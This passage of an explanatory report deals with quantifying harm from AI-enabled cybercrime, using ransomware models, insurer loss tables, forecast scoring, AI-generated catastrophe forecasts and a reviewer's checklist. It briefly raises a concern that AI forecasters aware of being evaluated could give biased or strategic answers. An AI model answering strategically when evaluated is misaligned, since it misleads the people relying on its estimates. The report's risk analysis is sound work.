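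An estimator has to simulate whole years to get that chance, drawing at random whether each rare attack succeeds and how much damage it does. An attack with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion in damage adds only $10 million to expected harm, far less than the $240 million from ordinary extortion, but it could account for the entire chance of a billion-dollar incident. The simulation also needs many runs, because even in 10,000 simulated years the attack would succeed only about ten times, and that count would typically vary by about a third between simulations.

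The cost of an extreme attack is uncertain too. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* says existing scenarios are hard to compare because they differ in method, assumptions and scope. It proposes a standard model that covers both the industries an attack hits first and the losses that spread through the economy while those industries recover. Counting only the losses in the industries hit first could put an attack below a legal limit that its full cost would exceed.

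A Bayesian network can set out what would have to happen for an unprecedented attack to succeed. Jackson and colleagues consider this useful even where the network predicts poorly. Researchers can watch for those specific conditions, although the probabilities still come from judgement.

### Whether the $1 billion conclusion survives

If defenders cancelled all the added harm from common attacks, the added harm from public access would still exceed $1 billion a year. To bring the central estimate below that, they would have to prevent 98.5% of the added harm across all pathways, or reduce existing crime enough to make up for it. The conclusion is therefore fairly secure for gross harm, but for net harm it depends on how much defenders gain, which Anterola and colleagues leave to a separate model.

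Switching is a more serious problem for a release decision. Anterola and colleagues compare public access with a world without AI, but attackers denied one model can use another. If the best alternative is a public model at GPT-5.5's level, releasing one at Mythos Preview's level raises total harm from $55.9 billion to $67.9 billion a year. That increase is $12 billion, or $2.4 billion with the lowest baseline. All of it comes from attacks on large firms, so better protection against phishing wouldn't reduce it. With the lowest baseline, the increase would fall below $1 billion if defenders prevented about 60% of it.

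If attackers can already download an equally capable model, the release adds almost no harm. This is now realistic, since AISI found that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview. Attackers may also switch methods. The table overstates the added harm if some of the extra ransomware attempts come from criminals who would otherwise have sent phishing emails.

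The robust conclusion is therefore that gross harm from cybercrime probably rises by more than $1 billion a year if anyone can use a model of this strength. Whether one company's release of such a model adds that much harm depends on what attackers can already use, which the July 2026 calculation doesn't include.

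## Check the estimate against events and decide what it can be used for

A harm estimate can be badly wrong even if its arithmetic is correct, because so many of its inputs are judgements. The usual check is to compare a model's predictions with what happened, as insurers compare flood models with flood records. Researchers can start doing this for common cybercrime, but for rare catastrophes they have to rely on weaker evidence, which limits the decisions an estimate can support.

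### Predictions that can fail

To test a harm model, someone has to derive a forecast from it before the outcome is known, although Murray and colleagues warn readers not to treat their results as a forecast. The forecast should name the quantity, the victims it covers, the source of the final figure, the date, and conditions such as which AI models attackers can use. "Ransomware will get worse" is too vague to test. In the invented extortion example, gangs with full use of the new model succeeded 120 times a year. A testable forecast from this example might be that police records published by mid-2028 will show 80 to 180 successful attacks on medium-sized firms in 2027.

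For yes-or-no predictions, forecasters often use the Brier score:

**Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²**

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. For ranges, the simplest check is to count how many contain the true value. About nine in ten 90% ranges should. Ten predictions are too few to judge this reliably, because a forecaster whose 90% ranges contain only 60% of outcomes would still get at least eight out of ten right 17% of the time. The width of the ranges matters too, since a range from zero to a trillion dollars would almost always contain the true loss but be too wide to be useful.

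Incident counts can also help an estimator choose between competing accounts of how attackers respond to safeguards. In the extortion example, there are 55 successful attacks a year if the safeguards hold and attackers mostly carry on as before, and 120 if attackers work around the safeguards. Suppose investigators count 70 successful attacks. That looks closer to 55, but if victims report only 60% of successful attacks, the true number is about 117. The estimator needs to settle the reporting rate before seeing the count, because afterward it is too easy to pick a rate that makes the count fit the model.

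Murray and colleagues compared their no-AI baseline with records once. In their ransomware model, ten gangs with about 100 people in total together collect roughly $20 million a year. Scaling this up to the roughly 3,000 people they believe do this work gives $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments worldwide totaled $813 million in 2024. The figures are reasonably close, but the scaling assumes that everyone earns about the same, and the comparison doesn't test the predicted effect of AI.

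### A test on 2026 ransomware losses

One prediction from SaferAI's 2025 risk models is close to testable. The models include a "saturated" level, at which AI reliably solves every task in both Cybench and BountyBench. The leading AI systems of 2026 solve nearly all of Cybench, so we can check whether ransomware losses have risen as the risk models implied.

The table gives the simulated experts' most likely values for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, with the benchmark that Murray and colleagues linked to each value. Multiplying the most likely values of the parts does not give the most likely total.

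| Quantity | Linked benchmark | Late-2025 AI | Both benchmarks saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | BountyBench | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | BountyBench | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of breaking in | BountyBench | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of running malicious code | BountyBench | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | BountyBench | 76% | 82% |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | Cybench | 70% | 71% |
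| Chance of encrypting the files | Cybench | 82% | 84% |
| Chance of getting the firm to pay | Cybench | 34% | 30% |
| Recovery cost per attack | Cybench | $0.70 million | $0.76 million |
| Total harm per year | Both | $103 million | $196 million |

The total nearly doubles, but almost all the sizeable increases are linked to BountyBench. Each input depends on only one benchmark, so saturating Cybench alone would barely change the model's prediction. BountyBench was still unsaturated in July 2026, and if it stays that way, steady ransomware losses in 2026 wouldn't be evidence against the model. Testing the model properly therefore requires current BountyBench scores.

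The predicted ranges are also very wide. The 90% range for total harm runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion with late-2025 AI and from $30 million to $2.9 billion at saturation. If we fit lognormal curves to those ranges, even a perfectly measured loss of $1 billion would favour saturation over late-2025 AI by less than two to one. Much of the width probably comes from uncertainty that both estimates share, such as how many gangs exist. The change in harm from year to year is therefore a better test than the total for any one year. The human experts' answers would be easier to test, because they implied a much larger rise in harm.

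The best loss records found for 2026 come from the insurer Resilience, whose *Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) covers claims by mid-sized and large firms. The last column below is the product of the other three.

| Half-year | Claims per 100 policies | Claims with a loss | Average loss | Losses per 100 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 49.6 | 6.3% | $846,000 | $2.64 million |
| Late 2024 | 38.6 | 7.2% | $907,000 | $2.52 million |
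| Early 2025 | 33.7 | 7.3% | $784,000 | $1.93 million |
| Late 2025 | 40.5 | 6.3% | $477,000 | $1.22 million |
| Early 2026 | 45.9 | 3.4% | $470,000 | $0.73 million |

Losses per 100 policies fell by 62% between early 2025 and early 2026. Claims became more frequent, but Resilience attributes this largely to lawsuits over data collection. It found no claim in early 2026 that pointed to a fully automated attack or to a flaw discovered by a frontier model.

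Resilience thinks AI has made social engineering (tricking people) more convincing. Social engineering's share of losses rose from 46.9% to 85.3% over the same year, but total losses were shrinking, so losses from social engineering fell from about $905,000 to $626,000 per 100 policies. Someone who looked only at the share would wrongly conclude that these losses had risen.

By contrast, the number of extortion cases rose roughly 30% in a year, according to a figure Resilience cites from Check Point Research, part of a security company. Among Resilience's own extortion cases, the share involving both theft and encryption, the type SaferAI modelled, rose from 29.4% in 2025 to 46.4% in early 2026. However, the 2026 percentages are consistent with a sample of only 28 cases, so the increase in that share could be due to chance.

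### Why the test is inconclusive

Attackers had little time to use the strongest models, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 and Resilience's data end in June. Neither release gave attackers the unrestricted access that SaferAI's model assumes.

Data on recent claims are also incomplete, because an insurer may not know the cost of a claim for months. If 6.3% of early-2026 claims eventually resulted in a loss, as in the previous half-year, losses would be $1.36 million per 100 policies. That is still below the figure for early 2025, but the average loss could rise too. Extortion accounts for 73% of losses but only 5.8% of claims, so a few late extortion cases could change the total considerably.

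Resilience's clients also differ from the firms in SaferAI's model. Their average revenue is about $2 billion a year, while SaferAI's pathway concerns firms with 75 to 250 employees. The clients have also improved their defences. The share reporting backups that nobody can alter rose from 79.9% to 85.2% in a year, and more of them now refuse to pay for stolen data. Falling losses could therefore mean that AI helped attackers very little, or that defenders improved faster. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) considers the net effect of the new AI models on cyber resilience still unknown.

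Losses were already rising quickly before these models appeared, so a 30% rise in extortion cases is no sign of an AI effect. Pain and Romanosky (2026) report that the median annual loss from a breach grew 15-fold in 15 years, or about 20% a year. Weiss reports in *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?* that insured ransomware losses rose from $500 million in 2019 to between $4 billion and $6 billion in 2025, or 41% to 51% a year.

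A better test would compare two groups for which the model predicts different effects from AI. SaferAI's results show successful attacks rising much faster against smaller firms than against large ones. Police action against a major gang could reduce attacks on both groups, so the gap between them is more informative than either trend alone. If cases rose 60% among smaller firms and 30% among large ones, cases among smaller firms would have risen 23% relative to those among large firms. This wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, because large firms might have improved their defences faster. The comparison would be more convincing if whoever made the estimate published the expected gap in advance, used data from several insurers and allowed a year for claims to settle.

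### What can stand in for a catastrophe

Even this kind of test is impossible for an event that has never happened. The earlier forecasts gave a major human-caused epidemic a 0.3% and a 1.5% chance per year. After a year without one, their Brier scores would be 0.000009 and 0.000225, both nearly perfect. It would take about 247 years without an epidemic to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1, while a single epidemic would favour the higher one by only 5 to 1.

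Near misses are more common. Resilience describes a finance chief who wired money after a call from criminals who had cloned the voices of the chief executive and a lawyer. The bank recovered all the money, so a record of losses would omit this successful attack. The insurer also cites JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operation that ran entirely without a human operator and corrected one failed step in 31 seconds. One such case shows that an automated attack is possible, but not how often one would succeed. Weiss treats recent cloud outages as near misses for insurers because a failure at one provider can hit many clients at once. Weiss suggests that actuaries revisit how often they expect such events.

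Suppose investigators record 20 break-ins a year at electricity companies, and none of the 100 in five years causes a blackout. By the rule of three, the chance that a break-in causes a blackout is probably below 3%. That is a loose limit, because at 20 break-ins a year it still allows up to 0.6 blackouts a year. The trend in break-ins may be more useful. If they rose to 60 a year and resembled the earlier ones, the expected number of blackouts would triple, even if none had occurred yet.

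Estimators can also check individual steps. Resilience cites a drop in the average time between a break-in and the intruder's first move to another machine, from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes. The drop suggests that defenders have less time to respond, but not that AI is the reason. Jackson and colleagues recommend *partial validation*, in which researchers compare a trial's result with the model's estimate before adding the result to the model. Forecasts of the Active Site laboratory trial were tested this way, and they badly overestimated how much AI would help. An estimator who used the trial's result to set the model's numbers couldn't then count the model's agreement with that result as a success.

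Better records would help with all of this. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal AI incident database modelled on aviation's safety reporting system. Jackson and colleagues explain that the aviation system grew out of companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. They also want modellers to list every assumption with its evidence, and to update their estimates both on fixed dates and when something important changes. For example, the test results of the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro should trigger an update to any estimate based on the assumption that attackers had only weaker alternatives.

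### Forecasts from AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes AIRO, the institute's weekly set of AI-generated forecasts. Four leading models search the web, read sources and give probabilities with short explanations. The institute publishes each model's answer and the median. The table compares the median forecasts from September 10, 2026 with experts' answers to a similar question, about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity.

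| By the end of | AI models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The institute reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on its ForecastBench test in July 2026, but it will be decades before anyone can score a forecast for 2050. The four models' forecasts for 2050 also ranged widely, from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

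All four models in the September group came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so their errors may be related. Jackson and colleagues worry about circularity when AI systems estimate the risks of systems like themselves. As models become more aware of being evaluated, their answers could become biased or even strategic.

The models' estimates of the likelihood of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when they were conditioned on AI capability in six months reaching the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast. This factor measures how strongly the forecasts link capability with danger, but it isn't evidence that the link is correct.

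For harm models, automated forecasting may be most useful on smaller questions. Each week, the same system could predict next quarter's extortion claims for several kinds of firm, building a record of forecasts that people could score.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers already estimate losses from unprecedented attacks. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack in detail and requires most insurers that offer terrorism cover to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centres in Virginia and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI disasters. They report that the terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year and that at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond.

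The exercise draws on insurers' experience in estimating losses, and a detailed scenario can reveal precautions worth taking now. But the insurers estimate only the harm per success, meaning the loss if the attack happens. They don't estimate the chance of an attack, the most uncertain part of the formula. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear plants costs more than $240 billion. The expected loss from a $240 billion attack is $240 million a year if its yearly chance is 0.1%, but $2.4 million if the chance is 0.001%.

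In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) describe a fuller version that adds probabilities. One team invents catastrophes, a separate team of underwriters estimates the probability and range of losses for each, and the process repeats. Their model sorts disasters into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has thought of. Each round moves some from the third group to the second. They want the two teams to stay independent, which should help keep whoever writes a vivid story from also deciding how likely it is.

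Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge that AI disasters, unlike a bomb in one city, could be global and trigger one another. They expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears as well as expose neglected risks. To do that, underwriters would need some basis for their probabilities, and they have no more past catastrophes to learn from than other experts do.

Real premiums would be stronger evidence, because an insurer that set them too low would lose money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI cover worth billions of dollars by 2030, but only with industry-wide coordination. It warns that many clients depend on a few AI developers, so one fault could produce many claims at once. Premiums also include the insurer's operating costs and profit, so an estimator couldn't treat them as a direct measure of expected harm.

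### The dispute over putting numbers on risk

Supporters of numerical estimates don't usually claim that today's figures are accurate. Murray and colleagues publish theirs partly so that experts can see exactly where they disagree. If one expert expects AI to double the number of gangs and another expects no change, they can look for evidence on that point, which they couldn't do if both had just called the risk "moderate". Developers can also use the estimates to compare the harm that safeguards prevent with their cost. In the earlier example with 100 gangs, the safeguards prevent $42 million of harm each year.

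Nuclear safety offers some support for this view. Critics attacked the probabilities in the US government's 1975 study of reactor accidents, and regulators partly withdrew their support for them in 1979. But the study had also found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the dramatic ones regulators had concentrated on. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with failures of that kind.

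Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues warned that detailed models can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Anterola and colleagues' total of $67.9 billion, for example, has three significant figures and no range. Estimates can also be manipulated. Changing one assumption more than doubled that total, and a developer with a product to launch could choose the version with the lower result. Jackson and colleagues note that developers have strong commercial reasons to play down their systems' risks.

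Verbal ratings have these problems too. A developer can choose the word "low" as easily as a favourable formula. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a word, but only if the developer also publishes the inputs and calculation or shows them to an independent reviewer. A number alone may be worse than a word, because readers will assume there is good evidence behind it.

The workshop paper, published in September 2026, sets priorities that address both concerns. On the technical side, Jackson and colleagues want:

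- capability tests designed for particular attack scenarios, with standard reporting
- ways to tell whether an estimate is a lower limit, a central figure or an upper limit
- several models of the same risk, so that people can see which conclusions survive different assumptions
- experiments that test parts of a model, and agreed measures of its quality

Two models' estimates of total harm may differ tenfold even when both show the same safeguard preventing more of it. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement about safeguards could matter more for decisions than the totals.

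They also want independent evaluators, possibly assigned at random so that developers can't choose a friendly one. Trusted bodies would see sensitive details withheld from the public, and the law would protect people who report a risk in good faith. An international panel could combine competing estimates, as the IPCC does for climate science. The workshop's participants pointed out that governments have pressured the IPCC to understate risks, and an AI panel would face similar pressure from companies.

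### When only a band is defensible

If the evidence can't support a specific figure, an estimator can give a band. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that traces routes from an AI system's features to harm, assigns each risk to a band and records the assumptions behind it. Bands work best with numerical edges, since a band called "moderate" has the same problem as verbal ratings. For yearly harm, the bands might be under $10 million, $10–100 million, $100 million to $1 billion, and above $1 billion.

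Reporting harm in bands avoids false precision but doesn't improve the evidence. In the simulation of the extortion example with independent inputs, harm had a 90% range of $72–797 million. That range covers parts of two bands, so an estimate should include both. The two bands would be enough to decide whether total harm stays within the developer's limit if that limit were $1 billion, but not if it were $100 million. With the lower limit, reporting only the "most likely" band would hide this uncertainty.

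### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can classify an estimate by the most demanding use it can justify. *Ranking* means choosing which risks or safeguards to work on first. *Audit targets* are levels that safeguards must meet, such as a maximum exposure factor. A *release decision* needs the strongest evidence, because a mistake may be impossible to reverse.

| Check | Ranking risks | Setting audit targets | Deciding a release |
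|---|---|---|---|
| An independent reviewer can see the pathways, formula and inputs | Required | Required | Required |
| No event has overturned a major assumption | Required | Required | Required |
| The order of risks or safeguards survives reasonable changes to the inputs | Required | Useful | Useful |
| The estimate names a limit on harm and who set it | – | Required | Required |
| It uses cautious values for unmeasured inputs and omitted pathways | – | Required | Required |
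| Auditors can measure what the safeguards must achieve | – | Required | Required |
| Tests support the assumed level of access under the planned release condition | – | Useful | Required |
| The estimate includes the tools attackers could use instead | – | Useful | Required |
| The conclusion survives both no switching and complete switching | – | Useful | Required |
| Someone has scored a dated prediction about an important part of the model | Useful | Useful | Required |
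| The whole plausible range falls on one side of the limit | – | – | Required |

For a biological attack, the scored prediction could be about a laboratory trial, because the check can't wait for an epidemic. If an estimate fails a check, the reviewer should assign it to a less demanding use and record which check it failed. The developer then knows whether to measure attackers' access, add a missing pathway or wait for next year's claims.
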